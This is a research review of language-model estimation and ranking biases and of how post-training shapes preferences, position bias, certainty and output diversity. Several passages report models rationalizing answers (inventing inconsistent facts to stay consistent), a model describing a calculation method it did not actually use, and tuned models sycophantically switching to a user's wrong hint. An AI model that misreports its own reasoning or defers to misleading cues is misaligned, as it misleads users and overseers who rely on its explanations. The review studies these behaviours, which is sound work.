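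In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalization by reversing questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten reasoned answers to each question. They flagged a pair if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of question.

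GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs flagged. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In some flagged pairs, the model gave the same film different release dates in its two answers, which let it answer both questions the same way. The base model Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, so post-training can't be the only cause.

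Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then lead to the answer. They consider rationalization, where the answer determines which facts the model gives, more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

These low rates don't rule out a bias towards famous items. A model that ranked terrorism as deadlier than heart disease would answer "yes" to one version of the question and "no" to the other. Its answers would be consistent, so this test would miss the error.

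A sound written argument does not prove that the model used it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model said it had used the standard method of carrying the one, but measurements inside it showed that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table. Estimate-then-rank avoids this problem at the ranking step, because anyone can check how the program sorted the numbers.

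### Whether the numbers favor famous items

With estimate-then-rank, fame would still affect the ranking if models overestimated quantities for famous things. Lehmann and colleagues' appendix on numerical errors can't show whether they do, because its error measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Estimates of twice and half the true value both score 0.67. A researcher could instead take the logarithm of the ratio of each estimate to the true value and test whether it rises with the number of mentions.

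Recent work on population estimates suggests a less direct effect. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of the 89 smaller block groups that make up those tracts. The estimates leaned towards a typical size, so a tenfold difference between block groups became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates and a 2.2-fold difference in Grok 4.7's.

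Shrinking estimates this way is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it doesn't change the ranking if it affects every item equally. For tracts, the rank correlation between estimated and true populations was 0.87 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.84 for Grok 4.7. But a model should shrink its estimates more when it has less information, and it may have less information about problems that receive little coverage.

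*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about demographic and health statistics. In English, average accuracy was about 50% for the United States and the United Kingdom but 20% for Nigeria. In a wider test covering all 54 African countries, the best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but only 26% on statistics, so it could know a lot about a country without knowing how large its problems are. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also found larger errors in estimates of public opinion for poorer and less connected countries.

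Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence can't explain the gap for Nigeria, because models scored about the same on the United States and the United Kingdom even though the United States is far more prominent. But a great deal has been written about both countries, and extra coverage may stop helping at that level while still mattering for countries with much less.

The next table shows how unequal shrinkage could affect a ranking, assuming that a typical problem causes 20,000 deaths a year. A tenfold difference in true deaths becomes a 7.9-fold difference in estimated deaths for well-documented problems and a 2.2-fold difference for poorly documented ones.

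| True deaths per year | Estimate if well documented | Estimate if poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 296,000 | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 7,000 |

Well-documented problems would rank higher than less documented ones of similar size when the problems are large, and lower when they are small. A regression with a single coefficient for mentions could average these opposite effects to nearly zero. Adding a term for mentions multiplied by magnitude would reveal them.

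### Estimates that don't add up

Block groups cover a tract without overlapping, so their populations should add up to the tract's. Shah and colleagues added up each model's separate estimates for the block groups and compared the sum with the model's estimate for the tract. The two typically differed by 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7, while random variation between runs would account for only about 5% or 6%. More reasoning didn't reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, which was 12.6% at medium effort and 13.4% at high effort.

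The mismatch depended on the number of parts. In tracts with five block groups, the sums were about a third too high, though the sample had only two such tracts. In tracts with two block groups, they were 1% too low for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13% too low for Grok 4.7. Shrinkage explains this pattern, because every small area gets an estimate close to the typical size, so the total grows with the number of areas. Splitting "infectious disease" into malaria, tuberculosis and HIV could therefore change its estimated size, just as it can change its share of a budget.

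The name of the unit also affected the estimates. Some census tracts contain a single block group, so the two are the same area. In a second study with 300 tracts and three GPT settings, models estimated the population of such an area to be 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called it a block group rather than a tract. Calling a problem a "regional outbreak" instead of an "epidemic" might similarly affect estimates of its deaths.

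A researcher can correct the mismatch without asking the model again. One method averages the model's total with the sum of its parts, then rescales the parts to match. If a model estimates 4,000 deaths for a category but its estimates for the parts add up to 5,000, the new total is 4,500 and each part shrinks by 10%. This correction made the tract estimates more accurate in every setting. Asking for all the numbers in a single prompt also made them add up, but usually made the block-group estimates less accurate.

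### Asking for several estimates at once

People can often improve an estimate by guessing more than once and averaging the guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this on language models. In the direct format, the model gave one number. In the multi-estimate format, it gave five numbers in a single answer, each with a weight, and a program calculated the weighted average.

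One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer was 2%. Its longer answer gave five estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 0.075 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer.

The first stage used six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and covered five kinds of bias:

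- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it
- hindsight, in which knowing an outcome changes a judgment of how predictable it was
- neglect of base rates, in which the model gives too little weight to how common something is
- the conjunction error, in which two things together seem likelier than one of them alone
- a preference for the status quo or a default option

Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, some comparing the formats and others measuring the biases. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. In that test, GPT-OSS 120B was told that an event had happened and asked how likely it was. The multi-estimate format moved its answers 10.7 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer.

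The effect of the multi-estimate format on anchoring also varied by model. It reduced Qwen3 8B's score on an anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS 120B's from 0.04 to 0.20, where 1 means that the estimate moves as much as the irrelevant number.

A follow-up separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four models solved two kinds of problems that have exact answers. In one, they updated a probability given new evidence. In the other, they calculated an overall success rate for two groups from either the groups' success rates or the equivalent failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how much answers differed between the success and failure versions.

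| Format | Error, updating | Error, success rates | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Short arithmetic reasoning, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points, apparently because the request led models to produce worse estimates. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed each figure by less than 0.07 points, so the weighted averaging wasn't the cause.

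Several estimates did better than a direct answer on the success-rate problems, but the advantage of the weighted format came mostly from one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Short arithmetic reasoning did best on every measure. But these prompts contained all the information needed to calculate the answer, whereas a model estimating malaria deaths from memory may lack facts that arithmetic can't supply.

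Another experiment with the same four models replaced the 0 to 100 answer scale with 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. This reduced an obvious symptom of bias, copying numbers from the prompt, but increased the models' errors by 6.8 to 11.5 points.

Jhang also asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur. The average error was 8.67 points when the models had to make the probabilities add up to 100%, and 7.40 when the prompt dropped that requirement and a program rescaled the answers afterwards. The improvement was small, and rescaling didn't clearly help identify the most likely outcome. But the result is consistent with the census results, where correcting the totals afterwards worked better than asking for all the numbers together. A researcher who wants budget shares could ask for amounts without fixing the total and rescale them later.

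### From size to importance

The length of a river has one true value, but the importance of a problem doesn't. A model's estimates can produce a ranking by importance only after someone decides which quantities matter and how to combine them. People who compare charitable causes often use three, with the formula

benefit of the next dollar = scale × tractability × neglect

Scale is the benefit of solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in spending would solve. Neglect is the percentage increase in spending from one more dollar, so it is high when spending is low. If tractability stays constant as spending grows, returns are logarithmic, as in the first row of the table on dividing a budget.

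Even perfect estimates leave room for disagreement. In this invented example, the two problems are equally tractable.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Years of life lost per death | 60 | 10 |
| Total years of life lost | 24 million | 10 million |
| Current yearly spending | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Years of life lost per $1,000 of spending | 4 | 5 |

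Problem B ranks first by deaths, A by years of life lost, and B again by the benefit of the next dollar. The switch from B to A depends on whether saving a child counts for more than saving an elderly person. The switch back to B depends on whether "important" refers to the size of the problem or the best use of new money.

Measures of scale can hide such judgments. *Interpreting the Morbidity Gap* (2026) cites work by Airoldi and Morton on a measure of disease burden that adds years lived in poor health to years lost by dying early. It calculates the years lost as the remaining life expectancy at the age of death.

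If someone dies at 80 with a remaining life expectancy of nine years, the burden is nine years. If a treatment instead gives them five more years in health so poor that each year counts as 0.6 of a year lost, and they die at 85 with a remaining life expectancy of 6.5 years, the burden is 5 × 0.6 + 6.5 = 9.5 years. A planner who minimized burden would refuse this treatment, while one who maximized healthy life would provide it.

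Combining estimates also combines their errors. If each of the three factors is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If all three errors push the product in the same direction, it is off by a factor of eight. A model might overestimate both the deaths from a problem because it is famous, which would raise the problem's rank, and the money already spent on it, which would lower its rank.

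Models aren't good at judging how far off their estimates might be. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), estimates of real-world quantities from six leading models were about as informative as five data points. Researchers can often use published figures for deaths and spending instead, but few problems have an agreed figure for tractability.

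A ranking also requires weights. If the researcher sets them, the ranking reflects the researcher's values as well as the model's knowledge. If the model sets them, the ranking may again depend on the question format. A third option is to infer the weights from the model's choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) did this for choices between drugs, policies and software, each shown with several attributes. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69% of the choices, while a statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80%, so the choices followed unequal weights to some extent.

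Some priorities may not fit any set of fixed weights. A person might care about tractability only when a problem is large enough to threaten a whole country, so the weight on tractability would depend on the problem's size. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which is about people's choices, notes that such priorities can produce cycles. A program that ranks by a fixed formula would remove the cycles, but its ranking would no longer match the person's priorities.

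## Post-training and the choice between given options

To learn whether post-training changes a ranking, a researcher has to ask a model the same questions before and after it. This is difficult because a base model hasn't learned to answer numbered questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice survey questions to three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 7B) and took the option number with the highest probability as the answer. The models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and for every question in most sets.

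Liu and colleagues therefore didn't score the base models' values. If a base model treated world problems the same way, its answers would mostly reflect the order in which the researcher listed the problems.

### Reading probabilities instead of answers

Recording only a model's top answer loses differences that its probabilities show. Suppose a base model compares malaria with homelessness and gives the first option a probability of 0.968 when malaria comes first and 0.931 when homelessness does. Its top answer is the first option both times. But malaria's probability averages 0.52 across the two orders (0.968 and 0.069), so the model leans slightly towards malaria.

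Averaging the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), gives a better estimate of how strong the preference is. Here the two values are about 3.4 and −2.6, and their average of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing malaria. Averaging removes the effect of position completely if position adds the same amount to the log-odds in every pair.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) follow two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training by reading probabilities in both orders. The OLMo-2 family has a base model and versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The Zephyr family has the base model Mistral 7B and versions after fine-tuning and DPO.

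Nik Khah and Bahreini had each model judge which of two very short stories was more creative. The prompt labeled the stories A and B and ended just before naming the more creative one, so that the next token would be a label. They compared the probabilities of A and B, repeated the comparison with the stories swapped, and averaged the results. A base model can do this because it only has to continue a sentence.

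### Checking that a model can judge

A model that can't do the task still produces probabilities. If it learns the task during post-training, a preference it already had might seem new because the model couldn't express it before. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tested whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

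| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, after reinforcement learning | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either word, but every post-trained model failed with "creative". Most of these tended to choose the story in the same position, whatever its content, but the fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

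A programming mistake made the "better" question read "more better". Two fine-tuned judges also passed with the grammatical version, at 95% and 97%. Putting the "creative" question into each model's usual chat format didn't help, so the word "creative" itself seems to have caused the failure.

Post-training can thus change what a question measures. Before comparing rankings, a researcher would need to check "more important", "more urgent" and "more pressing" separately at every stage of training. Passing the check would establish only basic competence, since the judges that reliably rejected scrambled stories preferred the story that matched the writing prompt in only 50% to 70% of pairs.

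### More predictable writing, similar judgments

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it prefer predictable writing, which would be a kind of familiarity bias. Each model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and 1,389 stories remained after the researchers removed empty ones. They then measured how surprising each story was by its average negative log probability per token under the other family's base model.

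Post-training made the models' stories less surprising, by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.0% to 24.9% for Zephyr. For Zephyr, the geometric mean probability of a token rose from 12% in the base model's stories to 21% after fine-tuning. DPO didn't reduce surprise further by this measure.

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers fitted an equation much like the one for salience, with surprise in place of mentions and length in place of magnitude:

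probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two stories of the same length. When the question asked which story was better, b went from −0.057 in the OLMo-2 base model to −0.069 in the final model. The average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so this change in b amounts to half a percentage point. Zephyr's b shifted towards less predictable stories, from 0.024 to 0.076.

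The study had only ten writing prompts, so a larger change could have gone undetected. The highest 95% upper bound on the shift towards predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model's total preference was about 2.6 points for an average pair, so the data can't rule out that this preference doubled.

Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, and stories from later stages were more predictable. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the equation, the final OLMo-2 judge's b changed from −0.069 to 0.011. They can't separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing by more heavily trained models.

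Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by producing more and less predictable stories with a single model. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Raising the randomness of its word choices did, but it also produced stories that contradicted themselves. A judge might reject those stories for being incoherent rather than for being unpredictable.

### How position bias can grow when first choices become less common

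Post-training made the judges more sensitive to length. When asked which story was better, Zephyr increasingly favored longer stories (c rose from 0.071 to 0.175), while OLMo-2 increasingly favored shorter ones (c fell from −0.069 to −0.158). When asked which was more creative, both families moved towards longer stories.

The judges also became more sensitive to display order when asked which story was more creative. The average difference between a story's probability in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 in Zephyr. This seems to conflict with the survey results, where OLMo-2's base model chose the first option almost every time and so could hardly become more biased.

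Liu and colleagues counted how often the first option had the highest probability, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how far the probabilities moved. A judge that gave whichever story came first a probability of 0.575 would always choose the first story, but each story's probability would differ by only 0.15 between the two orders. Suppose that after training, the judge gives one story a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes second. The difference has doubled to 0.30, but the judge now chooses the same story in both orders.

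The judges' probabilities became more spread out during training, so position could shift them further. The tasks also differed. Finishing a sentence about two stories is closer to what a base model has learned than following an instruction to give a number. In addition, the increase in order sensitivity was measured on the "creative" question, where the trained judges failed the competence check, so it may be smaller for questions on which they pass.

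Post-training doesn't stop the order of options from affecting survey answers either. Liu and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned versions of their three models five variants of each prompt. Answers to the variant with reversed options differed from those to the other four on 47% to 51% of questions, on average. The corresponding figures for the other variants were 28% to 45%.

### Training on a known mixture of opinions

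Comparing a company's base model with its assistant can't show which training examples changed the answers, so Liu and colleagues did the post-training themselves. They took survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained on half the questions, each reworded 25 ways, and tested on the other half.

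For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 training sets, in which one group's answers supplied from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. All models first went through supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt), or both in either order. Earlier stages used an even mixture, so that any imbalance came from the last stage.

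Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the model's answers match the Democratic majority on 85 questions and the Republican majority on 15. Its agreement with Democrats is 85%, so it has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The table averages this measure over three models, three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures that contained both groups' answers. The highest possible average is 25 points, because larger majorities have less room to grow. A 90% majority, for example, can grow by only 10 points.

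| Training after the base model | Amplification, questions used in training | Amplification, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

Fine-tuning and the training paths that ended in DPO amplified the majority view most. On questions outside the training set, the models still moved towards the majority group, but their answers were less one-sided than the mixture. If this carried over to world problems, training on examples about some problems could also change how a model ranks others.

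Part of the amplification may come from counting only top answers. A model that perfectly learned a 70–30 mixture on every question would give the majority's answer a probability of 0.7, so its top answer would always match the majority. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full probabilities and found less amplification, but still some.

However, their second measure compares the model with how people in each group actually answered, and the two groups often answered similarly. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans chose the first of two options, a model that gave that option a probability of 0.7 would get the maximum score for agreement with Democrats. A model that exactly reproduced the mixture could therefore appear to amplify it.

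DPO did make the models more certain. Liu and colleagues measured certainty from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. With an even mixture, average certainty was below 0.25 after fine-tuning alone and about 0.7 after fine-tuning and DPO.

The amplification was smaller when models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Their agreement with each group then roughly matched that group's share of the training answers, so they still favored the majority group.

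It is less clear that the models learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers running upwards from 1, the models' leaning usually reversed too. The models seem to have learned partly to prefer high or low numbers, which stood for stronger or weaker views in the training questions. A researcher who fine-tuned a model on ratings of world problems could mistake such a preference for an opinion unless they varied the order of the scale during training.

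### Whether later training removes a preference

Liu and colleagues also gave models a strong leaning during fine-tuning and then tried to remove it. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers removed the leaning for all 11 starting points in each of the three models. After DPO on an even mixture, Llama kept most of its original leaning, and removing a strong leaning took a clear majority of opposing answers.

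Combining DPO and GRPO preserved even more of the original leaning in most cases. When GRPO came last, no GRPO mixture could restore balance for 4 of Llama's 11 starting points, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo-2's. A model's final ranking may therefore depend on what it learned early in post-training, even if the later examples are balanced.

Leanings can also pass between models. Liu and colleagues trained small student models on opinionated teacher models' answers to word puzzles, knowledge questions and math problems. The agreement scores of paired teachers differed by an average of 63 percentage points on the opinion questions used to train them, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The effect is small, but it is one way different companies' models could come to share priorities without any training examples about them.

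### Where biases come from

Researchers disagree about whether models' biases come mainly from pretraining or post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on tests adapted from psychology. Two of the biases were:

- The certainty effect: people tend to prefer a sure payment to a gamble that is worth more on average.
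- Belief bias: people judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable, instead of by its logic.

Each test has a treatment version with the feature that triggers the bias and a control version without it. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chooses a target answer minus the same share for control prompts. If the model chooses a target answer on 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, the score is 0.20. The table shows scores before and after tuning. The OLMo figures come from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025).

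| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.65 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.09 to 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Instruct | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| OLMo 7B, OLMo fine-tuned | 0.00 to −0.13 | 0.04 to −0.32 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

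The scores moved further from zero in every case. But a base model can score near zero because it can't do the task. For example, a model that always chose the first of two options, shown in both orders, would choose the target half the time in both versions and score exactly zero.

The scores for a third bias, the decoy effect, fit this explanation. The treatment version adds an inferior third option, so a model that always chose the same position would pick the target a third of the time instead of half and score −0.17. GPT-3's two scores were −0.15 and −0.17. These scores don't prove that GPT-3 chose by position, but they show why researchers need to check a base model's competence before concluding that it is unbiased.

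Tuning can also reduce biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a 2026 study, cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that post-training makes models susceptible to misleading hints. The researchers added cues, such as a user's wrong guess, to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times before post-training and about 5,950 times after. In four of the five model families, the base model's count was less than 4% of the tuned model's.

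These figures are counts rather than rates, and a habit of choosing the first option could lower them. A model that always answered A would be right whenever A was correct, and would appear to resist any hint towards B. However, Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, which don't depend on the base model giving a sensible answer. The signal specific to the misleading cue was much weaker in the four base models than in the tuned ones.

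The fifth base model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave in 5,580 times, more than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter the base model's pretraining data and write some of it. They couldn't test whether this caused the difference, but it means a base model may already have learned from assistants.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky trained each of two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination and measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

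The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point and checked which points were close together. Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how well groups separate, was 0.104 when models were grouped by base and 0.028 when they were grouped by data. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

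Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because even when models were grouped by base, the groups overlapped heavily. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining data may not explain the whole difference. The experiment included no preference optimization or reinforcement learning, and its fine-tuning method adjusted relatively few parameters.

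This result is compatible with the earlier one because *Instructed to Bias* measured how much biases changed during tuning, while the later study measured which tuned models resembled each other. Tuning could bring out biases barely visible in a base model's answers, while the base model influenced their direction. The certainty effect fits this account, since it stayed positive in most tuned models based on T5 and negative in most based on OLMo, even after the researchers swapped the data.

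A priority ranking could work the same way, with pretraining determining much of the order and post-training making the ranking more definite. Comparing Hung's two assistants built from the same base model could have tested this, but one gave too few usable answers.

The base model can also influence post-training through the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama leaned towards words about agency, such as achievement and control, while those built from Gemma leaned towards words about communion, such as relationships and care. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one set of models the gap was still large after training on more than 630,000 human or machine preferences.

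### Shifts in different directions

Post-training doesn't affect all models' choices the same way. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models social situations in which a local custom conflicted with a personal preference. In one, a guest in India could wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food was hot. The models had to choose between the two actions, presented in random order.

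Instruction tuning made Llama much more willing to allow the personal preference and Qwen slightly more willing. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the custom, with the largest shift in Mistral. Borah and colleagues suggest that some companies' emphasis on helpfulness could explain the difference, but they base this on short public descriptions of the models and describe the link as only a correlation.

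The comparison also depends on the base models understanding the task. Because the options were in random order, a base model that always took the first one would follow the custom about half the time. Any firm tendency after tuning would then look like a change in values. The size of the shifts is also uncertain, because the tuned Llama model allowed the personal preference about 34% of the time in one of the paper's analyses and 74% to 78% in another.

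Some preferences hardly change between stages of post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B at several stages by comparing the probabilities of two sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The model gave the higher probability to the stereotypical sentence in 59.1% of pairs after fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. This format has no option labels or instructions, so it avoids the first-option problem. A similar test for world problems could compare the probabilities of "Malaria is a more important problem than homelessness" and the same sentence with the problems swapped.

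### Testing salience at each stage

None of these studies measures whether post-training makes a model's ranking of problems depend more on salience. The OLMo-2 models would suit such a test because their training text is public and their developers publish a version from each training stage. A researcher could count how often the text mentions each of fifteen causes of death, then ask each version which of two causes is the more important problem. Showing every pair in both orders to the base model and the three later versions would take 840 prompts in total.

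Each version would first have to pass a competence check, such as ranking heart disease above hiccups. The researcher could then average the log-odds over both orders of the two causes and use that average as the score in the salience regression. The predictors would be the differences between the causes in log deaths and log mentions.

Post-training could raise both b, the weight on deaths, and c, the weight on mentions, just by making the model more certain, as DPO did in the opinion experiment. If b rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and c from 0.1 to 0.3, mentions would have three times the effect on the log-odds, but their weight would still be half that of deaths. Comparing the ratio c / b across stages would show whether post-training had changed the model's priorities, provided that b was clearly above zero at every stage.

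## Post-training and the answers a model writes itself

If a researcher asks a model for the world's biggest problem a hundred times and gets "climate change" every time, the answers show the model's first choice but not how it ranks other problems. Researchers call this repetition mode collapse, and it is usually worse in assistants than in base models. Post-training might cause it by rewarding a few safe answers, or might reveal preferences the base model already had. Most of the evidence comes from stories, metaphors and random choices, not from lists of world problems.

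### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training narrows a model's answers because human raters like familiar text. They call this typicality bias. If raters tend to pick whichever of two equally funny jokes sounds more like other jokes, training makes the model more likely to tell that joke.

In their mathematical model, the reward for an answer is

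reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise

The base probability is the chance that the base model would write that answer, which serves as a measure of familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training maximizes the reward but also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength of β. The best solution is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

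If all the answers are equally good, only the base probabilities matter. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between those probabilities. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities for a model's answer to "What is the world's biggest problem?"

| Answer | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| War | 30% | 30% | 23% |
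| Poverty | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Malaria | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

The order stays the same, but malaria almost disappears from the answers. With γ = 4, there is a 75% chance that it would not appear in any of a hundred answers.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

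This is good evidence that raters favor probable text, but a probable answer may also be clearer or better organized, which a correctness rating doesn't capture. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the estimate used the average per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula would give γ = 6.7. If the bias applies to the average per token and every answer is 100 tokens long, γ is only 1.06.

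The bias may not be limited to human raters. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 had supplied the ratings for one of those datasets.

### Which stage removes the variety

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers were already similar after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, which suggests that raters' preferences are not the main cause. They gave four models the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used to show how alike finished models' answers are, and collected 50 answers to each request after every stage of post-training. The table shows the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request, where 1 means identical.

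| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest. In the Tülu models, however, DPO removed about a third of the remaining difference between answers. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which need different prompts, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the similarity or whether it was already present in the base models.

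Other studies disagree about which stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It compared two models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it during DPO. A third model, RL-Zero, skipped fine-tuning and DPO and kept at least 71% of the base model's variety, with a median of 94%. The loss therefore seems to depend on what the training examples contain rather than on any one method.

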